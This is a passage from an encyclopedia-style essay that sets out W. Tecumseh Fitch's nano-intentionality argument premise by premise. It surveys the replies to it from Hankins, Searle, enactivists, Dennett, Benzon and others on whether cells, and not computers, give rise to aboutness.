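# Critics and Reception of W. Tecumseh Fitch's Nano-Intentionality Argument

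## Fitch's argument, premise by premise

Nano-intentionality is the capacity of living cells to rearrange their own material in response to what happens to them, usually in ways that help them survive. The cognitive biologist W. Tecumseh Fitch coined the term in *Nano-intentionality* (2008), where he argued that this capacity is a root of the mind's power to think about things and that computers lack it. The argument belongs to an old dispute in the philosophy of mind over whether a system that merely processes information could mean anything by it.

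Philosophers use "intentionality" to mean the property of being about something. A thought about Paris has it, and so does a fear of spiders. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* (2003) defines it similarly and warns against confusing it with "intention" in the everyday sense. An intention to buy bread has intentionality, but so does the belief that bread is expensive. Franz Brentano, the nineteenth-century philosopher who revived the medieval word, held that all mental states have intentionality and that nothing else does. He also noticed that the object of a thought need not exist, since people can admire Sherlock Holmes. This makes it fairly hard to show that a cell has intentionality.

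A guidebook to Paris is about Paris only because someone wrote it that way and readers take it that way. Philosophers call this kind of aboutness derived intentionality. A thought about Paris seems to need no reader, so they call its intentionality intrinsic, or original. The philosopher John Searle argued that a computer's intentionality is derived from the programmer's, which Nanay describes as one of the most influential arguments against thinking computers. Anyone who accepts this argument must explain what brains have that guidebooks and programs lack. According to Conscious Entities (2008), a blog on the philosophy of mind, people who speak of intrinsic intentionality usually promise to explain it later, but Fitch tried to provide an explanation, opposing the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that nothing is intrinsically about anything.

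### The five premises

Fitch's argument breaks down as follows.

1. Eukaryotic cells (cells with a nucleus, such as amoebae, yeast cells and neurons) rearrange their own structure adaptively, even in circumstances that are new to them.
2. This capacity is a minimal form of aboutness.
3. Neurons keep the capacity, although they live inside a body.
4. Full intentionality, the kind that human thoughts have, needs the capacity as a building block.
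5. Existing computers and their components lack it.

The conclusion about computers follows from premises 4 and 5 alone. If full intentionality needs the cell's capacity and no computer has that capacity, then no computer has full intentionality, and any meaning in its symbols comes from people. Premises 1 to 3 explain how a brain could get what the guidebook lacks. A critic could therefore reject premise 2 and deny that an amoeba's flexibility is about anything, yet still suspect that every mind needs such flexibility. But the critic would then find it hard to explain why meaning should start with this property of cells rather than another.

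Premise 1 is biological. Fitch's 2008 definition of the capacity, quoted on the blog Teleomechanist, has three parts. The cell responds to a situation for which its DNA has not specifically prepared it, uses its own trial and error to find a response that works, and builds the result into its own structure, which becomes a record of that cell's past. Fitch was careful to call this remembering non-mental. A healing wound is a rough illustration, since the tissue that closes a cut forms a pattern that suits that cut and that no plan fixed beforehand.

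In *Nano-Intentionality*, a short essay for the website Edge, Fitch (2015) gave three examples. An amoeba engulfs a bacterium. A muscle cell makes more myosin, a protein that drives contraction, when a person jogs. A neuron extends its dendrites, the branches on which it receives signals, in response to the activity around it. The essay defines nano-intentionality more loosely than Fitch did in 2008, as the capacity of cells to respond to events by rearranging their molecules and changing their form.

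All three examples fit the loose definition, but it is less clear that they fit the strict one. Amoebae have been eating bacteria for a very long time, so the situation is hardly novel, and their change of shape need not leave a record. The muscle cell does keep a kind of record, but adding myosin under load looks like an evolved response rather than one the cell found by trial and error. The neuron fits the strict definition best, because its surroundings depend on the individual animal's experience, which could not be specified in a genome in advance, and its new branches last for a while.

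The restriction to eukaryotes is harder to defend. Teleomechanist's author pointed out that bacteria also move towards food and adapt to chemical signals, and found no good reason in the paper for leaving them out. The same post compares Fitch with Stuart Kauffman and Philip Clayton, who hold that a bacterium swimming up a glucose gradient already acts on its own behalf. Fitch's later work contains a possible dividing line. *Cellular computation and cognition* (Fitch 2023) credits both bacteria and single-celled eukaryotes with complex goal-directed behaviour, but mentions learning and memory only for the eukaryotes. That would match the third part of the 2008 definition, the record in the cell's structure, though the passage does not discuss intentionality. Where the line falls matters little for the argument about brains, since neurons are eukaryotic cells, but it matters more for whether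 "nano-intentionality" marks a real boundary in nature.

Premise 2 moves the argument from biology to philosophy. Fitch connects the two through goal-directedness. On his account, a cell's behaviour has a goal that no designer or observer gave it, and this is a microscopic form of "aboutness", far below human thought. He says there is nothing mystical about it, since cells acquired the capacity through ordinary evolution and biologists can observe the mechanism at work. Even if all of this is true, goal-directedness might not amount to aboutness. More biological evidence about cells can't settle that question, so premise 2 needs a separate defence.

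Premise 3 extends the capacity from free-living cells to cells in the brain. Fitch (2014), in *Toward a computational framework for cognitive biology*, describes neurons as eukaryotic cells with two billion years of inherited adaptability. Neurons also change their form when an animal learns.

Premise 4 covers the step from cells to human thought. According to the reading at Conscious Entities, cells working together form an information-processing system that inherits their faint aboutness and adds to it. The system has full intentionality only when it can model options and accept or reject them. Fitch therefore does not credit amoebae with beliefs, because on his account nano-intentionality is necessary for thought but far from sufficient.

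Brains consist of cells with this capacity, which is good evidence that human thought depends on it. But it is no evidence that every possible thinker needs it, just as birds having feathers is no evidence that flight requires them. To show that the capacity is necessary, Fitch needs a reason to think that something is missing without it, and the 2015 essay contains one.

### The loop from thought back to the neuron

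Fitch starts from a puzzle, which he traces to Kant, about what connects a thought to its object. Minds never have direct contact with the things they think about, and must work out what is there from photons, vibrations in the air and molecules. A sceptic can answer that nothing connects a thought to its object and that intentionality is an illusion. Fitch replies, following Schopenhauer, that mental events do have direct contact with the physical world in one place, the thinker's own body.

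Suppose someone wants a cup of coffee. The desire is a pattern of firing neurons, which reaches the arm muscles at the neuromuscular junction, where nerve meets muscle. The arm moves the cup, and the eyes and fingers register the result. Perception then changes the neurons. Some synapses (the contacts between neurons) strengthen, others weaken, and branches grow or withdraw, so the next thought runs through slightly different tissue. Fitch remarks that anyone who remembers the essay tomorrow will do so because some of their neurons changed form.

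A robot with a camera and an arm also has most of this circuit, since it acts, registers what happened and acts again. According to Fitch, it lacks only the last link, because events in the world do not reshape its transistors and so cannot change its future computations in that way. He concludes that the symbols in a chip have no intrinsic causal connection to the world and need human interpreters to give them meaning.

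The robot's symbols have some causal connection to the world, at least through the camera, so the argument depends on the word "intrinsic." Fitch explains that word only by pointing again to material that alters itself. The essay does not explain why experience must change the matter of the processor when it could change the stored data instead.

### "Currently" and "in principle"

Premise 5 rules out more in some texts than in others. In 2008 Fitch claimed only that no existing computer or computer component had the capacity, and that this gave an empirical distinction between brains and "currently existing artificial information processing systems". New hardware could make that claim false without affecting the rest of the argument.

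By 2015 Fitch was stating his claim more strongly. He wrote that the loop "cannot in principle be closed in a rigid silicon chip", and he ended by calling it a simple truth that machines do not think. But he also limited the need for human interpreters to "the foreseeable future", and allowed in an aside that the situation could change if "someone eventually designs a computer with nano-intentionality".

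These statements are compatible because the stronger one depends on the word "rigid". A chip that cannot change its form cannot close a loop that requires it to do so. That is true in principle, but almost by definition, and it does not apply to a computer made of less rigid material or establish whether real chips are rigid in the relevant respect. Fitch is committed to the claim that minds need material that can rearrange itself, and living cells are the only example he recognises so far, but this does not commit him to the view that only living things can think.

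Fitch also drew a practical lesson in his reply to Edge's question about machines that think. He feared that people would hand over responsibility for navigation, voting and finance to systems that "neither know nor care what they are computing about", but he did not fear an AI uprising. This lesson goes beyond what the five premises support. Trading software can wreck a market whether or not its symbols are about anything, as Fitch's own example of the financial crisis suggests, so a machine's lack of aboutness is weak evidence about how much harm it can do.

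### The biology in 2014 and 2023

In two longer scientific papers, Fitch developed the biology much further than the philosophy. In the 2014 review he again contrasted neurons, as living matter that modifies itself, with transistors that are "etched and fixed". He inferred that the distinction between software and hardware is misleading when applied to the nervous system, and that the mind is not a program running on the brain. He was arguing against the autonomy thesis, the view that researchers can study cognition with little attention to the tissue that carries it out. Defenders of that view point out that engineers could build a universal computer in many ways, from silicon or apparently from cells. Fitch agreed but replied that human language, and probably vision and motor control too, needs much less than a universal computer, and that details of implementation and timing become central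 in these more limited systems.

This seems like sensible advice on where cognitive scientists should look, and a person could follow it without believing that silicon is incapable of meaning. Fitch mentions intentionality only in passing in his section on single neurons, where he writes that their computing power brings the biology of living cells back into philosophical debates about it. The section mostly treats the neuron as a computer, so Fitch evidently accepts that brains compute. He reports that a single pyramidal cell in the cortex has roughly the power of a two-layer neural network. When the cell fires, the electrical change also travels back through its dendrites and gives each synapse a local teaching signal, so the cell learns by updating its physical form.

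The 2023 paper adds detail about where a neuron might keep its record of the past. Fitch argues that synapses are a doubtful place for it because a synapse stays strengthened for hours or at most days, and even the most durable changes in the spines that house synapses probably last a few months, while people keep some memories for life. He therefore looks inside the cell, to its signalling proteins and to the chemical marks that determine which genes the cell can read. Those marks can last as long as the neuron lives, using almost no energy. Neurons inherit this machinery because they are eukaryotic cells, which is premise 3 in computational terms.

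Gene regulation determines what type of neuron a cell becomes, but Fitch admits it remains unclear how far it also records an adult cell's individual history, which the 2008 definition requires. The growth and retraction of a neuron's branches is a safer example because there is now direct evidence that it plays a part in adult learning.

The 2023 abstract ends with consequences for the evolution of cognition and how to study it, and contains no claims about aboutness or what machines can mean. It draws a comparison with contemporary neural network models, whose units do little more than add up weighted inputs. Findings of this kind strengthen premises 1 and 3 but not premise 2, because a cell could keep an excellent record of its past without that record being about anything. They also leave the necessity claim in premise 4 no better supported than it was in the 2015 essay.

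Few people have answered Fitch directly. The reception consists of one journal exchange, a passage in Dennett's widely read book *From Bacteria to Bach and Back*, some commentary (partly on blogs), and scattered citations in work with other aims. One such work, *Biomolecular Basis of Cellular Consciousness via Subcellular Nanobrains*, extends the idea from cells to individual biomolecules.

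## Whether cells have aboutness, and how Fitch compares with Searle and the enactivists

In the 2008 post on Conscious Entities, Peter Hankins argued against premise 2, the claim that a cell's flexibility is already a minimal form of aboutness. He agreed that the amoeba's behaviour had a real and interesting directedness, and thought this a good area in which to look for the roots of intentionality, but he did not think Fitch had found any there.

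### The amoeba and the cloud

Hankins used the philosopher Paul Grice's distinction between two kinds of meaning. Spots mean measles because measles causes them, and they would mean it even if nobody had ever noticed. Grice called this natural meaning. The word "measles" means the disease only because people use it to communicate about the disease. Hankins classed the amoeba's directedness with the spots, and argued that natural meaning, when examined, tends to reduce to two other things. One is fitness for a result. A spade is fit for digging, but a large snowbank is equally fit for avalanches and a black cloud for rain, and neither has any real meaning. The other is derived intentionality. The spade is about digging only because someone designed it for that and someone means to dig with it. The amoeba is fit to survive, and human onlookers can't help reading a purpose into what it does.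 Hankins thought these two facts fully explain the amoeba's apparent meaning, which leaves Fitch no basis for his argument.

A reader, Steve Esser, objected to the comparison with a cloud because a cell keeps the solutions it finds, whereas a cloud hit twice by the same gust of wind reacts the same way each time. Hankins conceded that he might have been too negative, that the difference was important, and that this kind of responsiveness was a prerequisite of intentionality. But he still held that the cell had only highly complex natural meaning, and that original intentionality must come from non-natural meaning.

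Esser was right that a cloud is a poor match for an amoeba, but a river is a closer match. A flood can cut a new channel that guides the next flood, so the river has responded to something new and kept a record of it. But the new channel isn't good for the river in any sense. Fitch's definition therefore depends mostly on the word "adaptive", and Hankins suspected that observers supply exactly that part.

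Hankins's own suggestion also has a problem, because Grice explained the meaning of words by what speakers intend their hearers to think. Intentions and thoughts already have intentionality, so this kind of meaning can hardly be its source. Another commenter preferred the view of the philosopher Fred Dretske, who held that natural meaning is necessary for original intentionality and becomes it when a few further ingredients are added. On that view, Fitch could be partly right. The same commenter complained that Fitch used "aboutness" to mean sometimes "function" and sometimes "goal", which made the argument hard to follow.

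A thing may have a goal of its own without being about anything. *Naturalizing intentionality* gives as examples the stomach, whose purpose is to digest food, and the blink reflex, whose purpose is to keep sand out of the eye. Nobody's mind conferred these purposes, and they can go unfulfilled, which makes them a little like thoughts about things that don't exist. Insisting that they are purposes only by analogy with human ones would beg the question, so Hankins may have been too quick to suppose that any purpose in the amoeba must come from onlookers. But stomachs and reflexes are not about anything either. This is a worse problem for Fitch than the cloud, because he could be right about intrinsic goals and still not have shown aboutness.

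Philosophers often argue that aboutness requires the possibility of error. Dretske's example was a marine bacterium containing tiny magnets. In the northern hemisphere the magnets steer it towards geomagnetic north, away from the oxygen near the surface, which would kill it. A bacterium from the southern hemisphere, whose magnets work the other way round, would swim towards the oxygen and die if someone moved it north. Dretske thought this a plausible case of misrepresentation, though others doubt that such a rigid mechanism represents anything. If he was right, a creature that learns nothing from its experience can have a simple form of aboutness. A muscle cell that makes more protein after a run changes its structure usefully, but it is hard to say what it could be mistaken about. Fitch's test and the test of error therefore pick out different things. To defend premise 2, Fitch would need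 to say what a cell's new structure is about and how it could be wrong.

There is also dispute over whether the goals themselves are real. Abramova and Villalobos (2015), in *The Apparent (Ur-)Intentionality of Living Beings and the Game of Content*, argue for something close to Hankins's suspicion, though they do not cite Fitch. They criticize the idea of "Ur-intentionality", a basic directedness towards the world which some philosophers attribute to simple organisms that represent nothing. They argue that nonliving things also meet the criteria that might be used to identify it. If the criterion is responding to some things and ignoring others, water meets it, because it mixes with wine but not with oil. If the system must also keep its identity through the encounter, a metal bowl does so while it rusts. If the system must actively hold itself together, a candle flame and a star both do.

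Fitch could answer that none of these things finds a solution by trial and error, but Abramova and Villalobos have a case that does, the Homeostat. The cybernetician W. Ross Ashby, who studied how systems return to a steady state after a disturbance, built this fairly simple electromagnetic machine. Ashby remarked that a medieval scientist would have said a pendulum "seeks the centre". Living things look far more purposeful because they keep many variables steady at once, and because some of their feedback loops adjust others. When something hurts an animal, one loop keeps changing the animal's behaviour until the stimulation falls back within bounds. The Homeostat worked on the same principle. According to Abramova and Villalobos, organisms differ from such machines in that they disintegrate without a constant exchange of matter and energy, while a thermostat without power merely stops.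 They conclude that an organism's goals are an appearance that observers have good reason to see, just as they have good reason to see the Sun go round the Earth.

The Homeostat is a difficult case for Fitch. It searches for a response that works and keeps it, yet few people would say that its settings are about anything. He could reply that the machine changes its settings while the cell rebuilds its material, but he would have to explain why rebuilding adds meaning.

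The comparison with the Sun is less convincing. Astronomers showed that the Sun does not circle the Earth, but Ashby's explanation of how a system can reach a goal does not show that it never had one. The observers who supposedly read goals into the amoeba are also organisms made of feedback loops, so their purposes need explaining as well. Abramova and Villalobos think that intentionality arises with language, as agents repeatedly adjust to one another, but they only sketch how this happens.

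### Cells inside animals

Even if an amoeba has a faint form of aboutness, a neuron might not. One commenter on Hankins's post wondered whether it was a category mistake to credit the cells inside an animal with something that belongs to single-celled organisms. An amoeba is a whole creature, and its behaviour keeps that creature alive. A neuron is a part of one. (Dennett was more willing to treat neurons as little agents.)

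Fitch extended the property to neurons on the ground that they, like most cells in the body, can still rearrange their own structure. They can, but it is less clear that they do so to preserve themselves. Schlicht and Starzak (2019), in *Prospects of enactivist approaches to intentionality and cognition*, quote a passage from the 2008 paper in which the cell's rearrangements preserve and extend "its individual existence". That describes an amoeba well but a neuron less well, since a neuron's new branches mostly serve the animal, and large numbers of neurons die on schedule while a brain develops. Fitch could say that a neuron still pursues its own survival and that the body is organized so that this usually helps the animal. This may be true, but showing it would take evidence about what neurons gain from their activity, not just evidence that they change shape.

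Schlicht and Starzak leave open the related question of how something can be both an autonomous cognitive system and part of a larger one, and they mention the *E. coli* bacteria that live in humans. Neurons make the question harder because they have lost far more of their independence than gut bacteria have.

The phrase "most cells" raises a further difficulty. If liver and skin cells also have nano-intentionality, a large collection of cells that have it need not think, so the brain's special role must come from how its cells connect and exchange signals. Hankins noticed this and was surprised that Fitch relied, for at least half of his explanation, on the kind of functional organisation he otherwise rejected.

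It is also unclear what a thought inherits from its neurons. When someone thinks about Paris, none of the neurons involved interacts with Paris. If a neuron's growth is about anything, it is presumably about the chemicals and signals that reach it. Fitch can still say that thoughts need cells with their own goals, but something else has to determine what a thought is about, probably the whole animal's history of interacting with the world.

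### Searle and the causal powers of brains

Hankins thought that Fitch's ideas would fit well with John Searle's, and the two do agree about computers. In Searle's view, which he called biological naturalism, brain processes cause mental states, and these states are features of the brain roughly as liquidity is a feature of water. He argued that running a program is not enough to produce a mind, because a thing that thinks must have causal powers equivalent to the brain's. He allowed that things other than brains could have these powers. People have built artificial hearts, he pointed out, and they might build an artificial brain once they know how the real one produces a mind.

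Searle left the powers in question for future neuroscience to specify, but Fitch proposed one. In the passage that Schlicht and Starzak quote, he calls a cell's ability to rearrange its own molecules the "core causal power" underlying nano-intentionality. This gives biologists something to look for, and it partly answers a complaint that the philosopher Jerry Fodor made against Searle in 1980. Fodor could see how a thought's causal connection to a tree might help make it a thought about a tree, but not how being made of hydrocarbons would help. Fitch can agree that hydrocarbons as such don't matter, and say that the material must be able to reshape itself. But Fodor could then ask how reshaping helps a thought to be about a tree. Fitch's best answer is the loop from thought to action to perception and back to the neuron, and much of that loop is a causal connection to the environment, which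 is what Fodor had recommended.

Searle would probably have rejected premise 2. He distinguished intrinsic intentionality from "as-if" intentionality. A thirsty person wants to drink, but a dry lawn that people call thirsty wants nothing and only behaves in some ways as if it did. Fitch might protest that an amoeba, unlike a lawn, works out for itself how to get what it needs, but Searle's view of biological functions suggests that this would not have persuaded him. He argued that the heart pumps blood whether or not anyone is watching, but that calling pumping its function means judging it by a standard, such as survival, that observers supply. Hankins said something very similar about the amoeba.

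Searle also held that an unconscious state can be about something only if it is the kind of state that could become conscious. Fitch does not say that an amoeba's adjustments could become conscious, and he describes the cell's memory as non-mental. By Searle's standard, then, the amoeba would have no intrinsic intentionality, however well it adapted.

Fitch and Searle also disagree about what has to happen above the level of the cell, where Fitch relies on information processing. Searle thought that the kind of information processing a computer does exists only relative to someone who interprets it, so he could hardly have accepted it as half of the explanation.

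The neuroscientist Anil Seth has recently adopted the term biological naturalism in the debate about AI. He argues that consciousness probably depends on being alive, partly because brains exist to regulate bodies that must constantly maintain themselves. He also doubts that anyone can cleanly separate what a brain does from what it is made of, which resembles Fitch's remarks about software and hardware. But Seth mainly asks whether a machine could be conscious. Consciousness might well require a living body even if no single cell were about anything, so his position does little to support premise 2.

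### Enactivism and the living cell

Enactivists are more sympathetic to premise 2 than Searle is. They hold that cognition arises from what an organism does to keep itself alive and deal with its surroundings. Evan Thompson, whose book *Mind in Life* appeared a year before Fitch's paper, builds on the idea of autopoiesis developed by the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela. An autopoietic system continually produces its own parts. In a cell, for example, chemical reactions make the membrane, and the membrane holds the reactions together so that they can continue. In his *Reply to Commentaries*, Thompson (2011) says that ordinary cell theory, on which organisms consist of cells and cells come from other cells, doesn't explain the organisation that makes a cell an individual.

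The surroundings of a system that must keep producing itself matter to it. Sugar, for example, is food only because organisms such as bacteria need it. Thompson calls the activity that gives things this significance sense-making, and he finds the origin of intentionality there. He also defends life-mind continuity, the thesis that a mind's organisation is an enriched version of a living thing's.

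This account gives a reason to think that the cell's goals are its own, because a cell that fails to get food stops existing, whatever anyone thinks of it. It also offers a reply to the candle flame objection, since a flame maintains itself but does not make a boundary and regulate what crosses it. The reply is not decisive, because Abramova and Villalobos also start from autopoiesis, in Maturana's version, but deny that cells have goals at all.

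Bacteria also produce themselves, so Thompson has no reason to limit goals to cells with a nucleus. If continual self-production gives a cell its goals, then Fitch was wrong to exclude bacteria. He could reply that aboutness requires a cell to record its own past, but enactivists would ask why.

Matthew Sims sets a different lower limit in *A Continuum of Intentionality*, which appeared in the same journal as Fitch's 2008 paper but does not cite it. He places bacteria and plants at the weak end of a scale and human conceptual thought at the strong end, with a creature's position depending on how far into the future its representations reach. Intentionality begins with allostasis, in which an organism adjusts in advance to what it is likely to need, so merely keeping a variable such as temperature steady does not qualify. This seems more principled than requiring a nucleus, but it would not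 treat all of Fitch's examples alike. Healing a wound would seem not to qualify, because it deals with damage that has already happened. A muscle cell that grows after exercise is a harder case, since it is responding to the last run but will also be better prepared for the next one. Sims is arguing against the philosopher Fred Adams, who reserves cognition for creatures whose states have conceptual content, a criterion that would exclude both amoebae and bacteria.

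Whether meaning belongs to the cell or to the organism matters a great deal for an animal, but not for an amoeba, which is a single cell. Enactivists say that the animal is directed at its food, and that its neurons contribute to this without being directed at the food themselves. Thompson leaves open whether an animal is autopoietic in its own right or an autonomous system that depends on the autopoiesis of its cells. Either way, the relevant organisation is the animal's, so this kind of theory doesn't require neurons to have aboutness of their own.

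Alex Levine explicitly follows Fitch and reaches a similar position in a 2013 conference abstract, *The Bilaterian Body Plan and the Evolution of Intrinsic Intentionality*. He agrees that intrinsic intentionality is biologically real but looks for it in the body plans within which nervous systems arise. Jellyfish and their relatives have a gut with a single opening. Bilaterians, the group that includes worms, insects and humans, typically have a gut that runs from one end to the other, and sense organs in particular places. Levine writes that such animals "don't just move; they are going somewhere". He calls this intrinsic direction and holds that all higher forms of intrinsic intentionality presuppose it. An abstract leaves little room for argument, and it is not obvious why having a front end should amount to being about what lies ahead. Still, Levine shows how someone could accept Fitch's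 conclusion about animals without premise 3.

The enactivists' dispute over representation may matter most for premise 2. Schlicht and Starzak, among the few in this literature to discuss Fitch by name, note that he uses "intentionality" and "aboutness" interchangeably. They prefer to separate the two, since an organism can be directed at something it needs without any internal state that represents it. The radical enactivists Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin go further and say this is true of all basic minds. On their view, content that can be true or false arrives only with public language and shared practices. *The Emergence of Ur-Intentionality*, by Heras Escribano and Martínez Moreno, describes the resulting programme, which starts from basic directedness and tries to explain how content arose from it. *Evolving Enactivism*, a Brains Blog post about Hutto and Myin's book, adds that living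 agents without representations can still adapt flexibly rather than being controlled by their stimuli.

Fitch could adopt this view and claim only that cells have directedness. Premise 2 would then be much easier to defend, since he would no longer have to say what an amoeba's new shape is about or how it could be false. But he would have more to explain at premise 4, which has to connect what cells do to thoughts about Paris. Hutto and Myin explain such thoughts through language and social practice, and their account gives no special role to a neuron's ability to rebuild itself.

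## Dennett on neurons as agents, and his dispute with Fitch over software

Fitch called his 2008 paper a defence of intrinsic intentionality, and Daniel Dennett was the best-known philosopher to deny that there was any such thing. Dennett answered the argument that a computer's intentionality is merely derived by saying that people's is derived too. In his view, natural selection designed human beings as survival machines for their genes, so human intentionality derives from natural selection just as a robot's derives from its engineers. He held that a shopping list in the head has no more intrinsic intentionality than one on paper. Nanay (2006) objected in *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines* that a programmer's design is enough to explain what a program is supposed to do, but the selection of ancestral minds is not enough to explain what a living person's mind is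 supposed to do.

Dennett also had a theory of how a mind could consist of mindless parts. In *Brainstorms* (1978), he argued that it is harmless to explain the mind by little men in the head, or homunculi, as long as each one hands its work to several stupider ones. A single little man who watches the incoming pictures would not explain vision, because his own vision would need explaining. Conscious Entities illustrates Dennett's approach with a visual homunculus that passes its picture to specialists in lines and colours, and so on down to one that only reports whether a spot is white. A machine can do that job, so no little man is left to explain. Philosophers call this strategy homuncular functionalism. According to Gessell and De Brigard's *The Discontinuity of Levels in Cognitive Science* (2018), the division stopped at neurons, which scientists could supposedly describe without mentioning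 goals or beliefs. Fitch attributed goals to neurons, so he disagreed with this theory too.

### Neurons that compete for a living

In 2008 the website Edge asked its contributors what they had changed their minds about. Dennett (2008), in *Competition in the brain*, answered that he should have divided the mind at least one step further. He had pictured its smallest parts as members of a cooperative bureaucracy, but he now thought each neuron competes with others for the energy and raw materials it needs, as its single-celled ancestors did. Neuroscientists describe dopamine as a currency of reward, and Dennett said a neuron could use it to buy greater influence in its networks.

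The parts of an ordinary computer do not compete like this. The power supply gives every circuit ample power, so "no circuit risks starving", and a scheduler allots processor time in turn. Dennett suggested that people dimly recognise this when they say that a computer could never care about anything. On his account, a computer does not have to care because its internal economy contains no risks or opportunities. He saw no reason why silicon should be less suitable for caring than organic molecules, so he thought it was a mistake to blame the material.

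Dennett kept most of his older theory. He still thought neurons were robots, and joked that if they were conscious then so was athlete's foot. He also still held that a machine could replace any one of them, and that the intelligent control of behaviour was computation.

Dennett does not mention Fitch in this essay. Fitch thinks a cell matters because it rearranges its own material, while Dennett thinks it matters because it has something to lose. A muscle cell that adds protein after a run meets Fitch's criterion, but Dennett thinks most of the body's cells do stereotyped work with little competition, like sterile worker ants. This gives Dennett a better explanation than Fitch's of why brains think and livers don't, though he would need evidence that neurons compete more than liver cells do. He also doesn't need to exclude bacteria, which he lists among the neuron's more distant cousins.

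The LessWrong post *questioning computationalism* argues against Dennett that a program could compete for resources without changing the form of a single transistor. It points out that genetic algorithms, which copy the more successful of many candidate solutions and discard the rest, have simulated competition for decades. Dennett partly answered this in the 2008 essay, where he allowed that processes in a computer may bid for priority but said that the result is still a queue and "not a struggle for life". It is unclear how much of a struggle he would have required.

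Hankins wrote on Conscious Entities in 2008 that Dennett had called the dispute with Fitch a misunderstanding and said he agreed with him. Hankins's account was indirect, since he had come across Fitch's paper through another writer's discussion of Dennett's response. But Dennett said something similar at Oxford in 2013, when he described the paper as a criticism of him on the surface and recommended it as a useful study of the same problem. Hankins thought Dennett objected to intrinsic intentionality only when people offered it as a brute fact, and did not much mind the name once someone supplied a naturalistic account. That seems right, but it does not resolve Dennett and Fitch's disagreement about computers.

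In the first of two talks on the subject in 2013, given for Edge, Dennett speculated that a genetic switch might restore some of the selfish behaviour of free-living cells in human neurons. Hankins objected on Conscious Entities that neurons depend too heavily on the glial cells around them to live independently, and that they probably evolved from cells already specialised for detecting chemicals, so that they may be "domesticated twice over". Hankins also accused Dennett of confusing what a neuron does as a living cell, which is to grow and metabolise, with its job of firing. If the growth became uncontrolled, the result would be cancer. This distinction is too sharp, because a neuron that grows a new branch changes which signals it receives. Fitch's account of learning depends on this link between growth and signalling.

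The second talk, at Oxford, was about architecture. In its abstract, which New Savanna (2015) quotes, Dennett wrote that a computer's parts are nearly identical, very reliable and told what to do next by signals from above, whereas no two neurons are alike. He argued that neurons have semi-independent projects, so only something like bargaining and "political coalition-forming" could control them. He concluded that a computer built from such parts would need an architecture quite unlike those AI researchers had devised.

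### Speaking French as a virtual machine

Fitch's 2014 review denied that the mind is a program running on the brain, and *Physics of Life Reviews* published several short replies. In one of them, *The software/wetware distinction*, Dennett (2014) accepted that neurons are agents that modify themselves. But he argued that their plasticity is the brain's way of taking on an unlimited variety of temporary roles, which a silicon computer can also do. He wrote that learning "installs" virtual machines (in computing, software that makes one computer behave like another) in the brain, such as one for speaking French and another for sight-reading Mozart. In his account, learning has to work around the neurons' own talents, but the resulting virtual machine shapes the dispositions of the whole brain so strongly that people can predict and explain behaviour at that higher level.

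This view has considerable merit. Two French speakers have differently connected brains, yet we can predict fairly well from a grammar book how both will conjugate a verb. Their neurons changed form while they were learning the language, but that does not make the predictions less accurate.

But Fitch was also asking what makes the speakers' words mean anything, and a successful prediction does not obviously explain that. For Dennett it very nearly does, because he held that to have beliefs is to be a system whose behaviour the intentional stance reliably predicts. So their disagreement about software depends on their older disagreement about intentionality. Fitch maintained both positions in his Edge essay the following year.

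William Benzon took Fitch's side in *Dennet’s WRONG* (2015), a post on his blog New Savanna. He pointed out that anyone can wipe a program from a computer without damaging the computer, but nobody can remove a person's Basque, or knowledge of Chinese history, and leave everything else intact. Benzon noticed that Dennett put "installed" in quotation marks, which he had not done in a 2009 paper that described words as software. Benzon thought Dennett knew that the distinction between hardware and software did not really fit the brain but wanted to keep using it.

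Three days later, in New Savanna's *Follow-up on Dennett and Mental Software* (2015), Benzon added that "virtual machine" was a technical label without technical content, since nothing engineers know about virtual machines helps explain how a brain does long division. Benzon agreed with Dennett that studying neurons alone will not explain what the brain does, but thought the missing higher-level concepts should come from the study of nervous systems.

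Benzon's complaint about the word "software" matters mainly for what Dennett could infer about machines, since Dennett could give up the word and keep his claim about levels of explanation. A program written for a virtual machine will run on any computer that implements that machine, whatever the computer is made of. Engineers can rely on this because they specified the virtual machine exactly. Nobody has specified a French-speaking machine in the brain, so calling the ability to speak French a virtual machine gives no reason to think it would run on silicon, and Dennett needs a separate argument for that. Benzon did not see how Dennett could still treat the material as irrelevant after granting neurons some independence, though he did not claim that running the skill on silicon was impossible.

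### How much of Fitch's argument Dennett accepted

Dennett cited Fitch's nano-intentionality in *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017), alongside the neuroscientist Sebastian Seung's "selfish neurons" and "hedonistic synapses". In passages that Gessell and De Brigard quote, he still expected a theory of the mind to end in parts that a machine could replace, but he now looked for those parts inside the neuron. He wrote that the proteins that haul material around a cell are "motiveless automata", while neurons are more enterprising than the clerks he had once imagined. This changes his position less than it seems to, because if machines could replace every part of a neuron, then presumably a machine could replace the whole neuron, as he had said in 2008.

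In the book, Dennett also repeats his view that the problem with computers is that engineers have organised them into planned bureaucracies, which suppress exploration and improvisation at every level. He does not think the problem is that computers are made of "the wrong kind of stuff".

Dennett therefore accepted premise 1, that cells adapt flexibly, and premise 3, that neurons keep this ability inside a brain. He reinterpreted premise 2, that the ability is a minimal form of aboutness. Taking the intentional stance towards a neuron means treating it as an agent because this helps predict what it will do, and Dennett was willing to take the same stance towards a thermostat or a chess program. Computers also have intentionality in this sense, so granting it to neurons gives Fitch's argument very little support.

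Dennett also came close to accepting premise 4, that full intentionality needs cells' capacity as a building block. He suggested that genuine minds need parts with needs of their own, but this requirement concerns how the parts are organised, and he did not require a material that reshapes itself. He agreed with premise 5 that existing computers differ from brains in an important way, and could have accepted the premise roughly as Fitch worded it in 2008, when it covered only existing machines. However, he rejected the idea that silicon was the reason for the difference.

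Dennett and Fitch may have been closer in practice than their dispute suggests. According to Gessell and De Brigard, Dennett had held since at least 2003 that other materials might in principle do what a neuron does, but probably could not in reality.

### A network that tracks property P

Bryce Gessell and Felipe De Brigard, who both studied under Dennett, argue that his change of mind creates a problem he had not noticed. Under the older theory, scientists start with something a person can do, such as remembering, and divide it into simpler jobs like encoding and retrieval. They need less talk of goals and information with each division, and none at the level of neurons. If they have to treat neurons as agents, such talk returns at that level, and its content changes, because a description of a neuron's goals should mention only what matters to the neuron.

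They ask the reader to imagine scientists studying a small network of neurons. The evidence suggests that the network's function is to predict whether some property P is present and then to check. The scientists find that it belongs to a larger network, which they describe in the same way, working upwards. Meanwhile, psychologists analyse memory from the top down. P need not appear in the psychologists' analysis, however detailed it is. For example, P might be a regularity in the timing of incoming signals that affects how these cells fare, but that nobody would mention when explaining how a person remembers a birthday.

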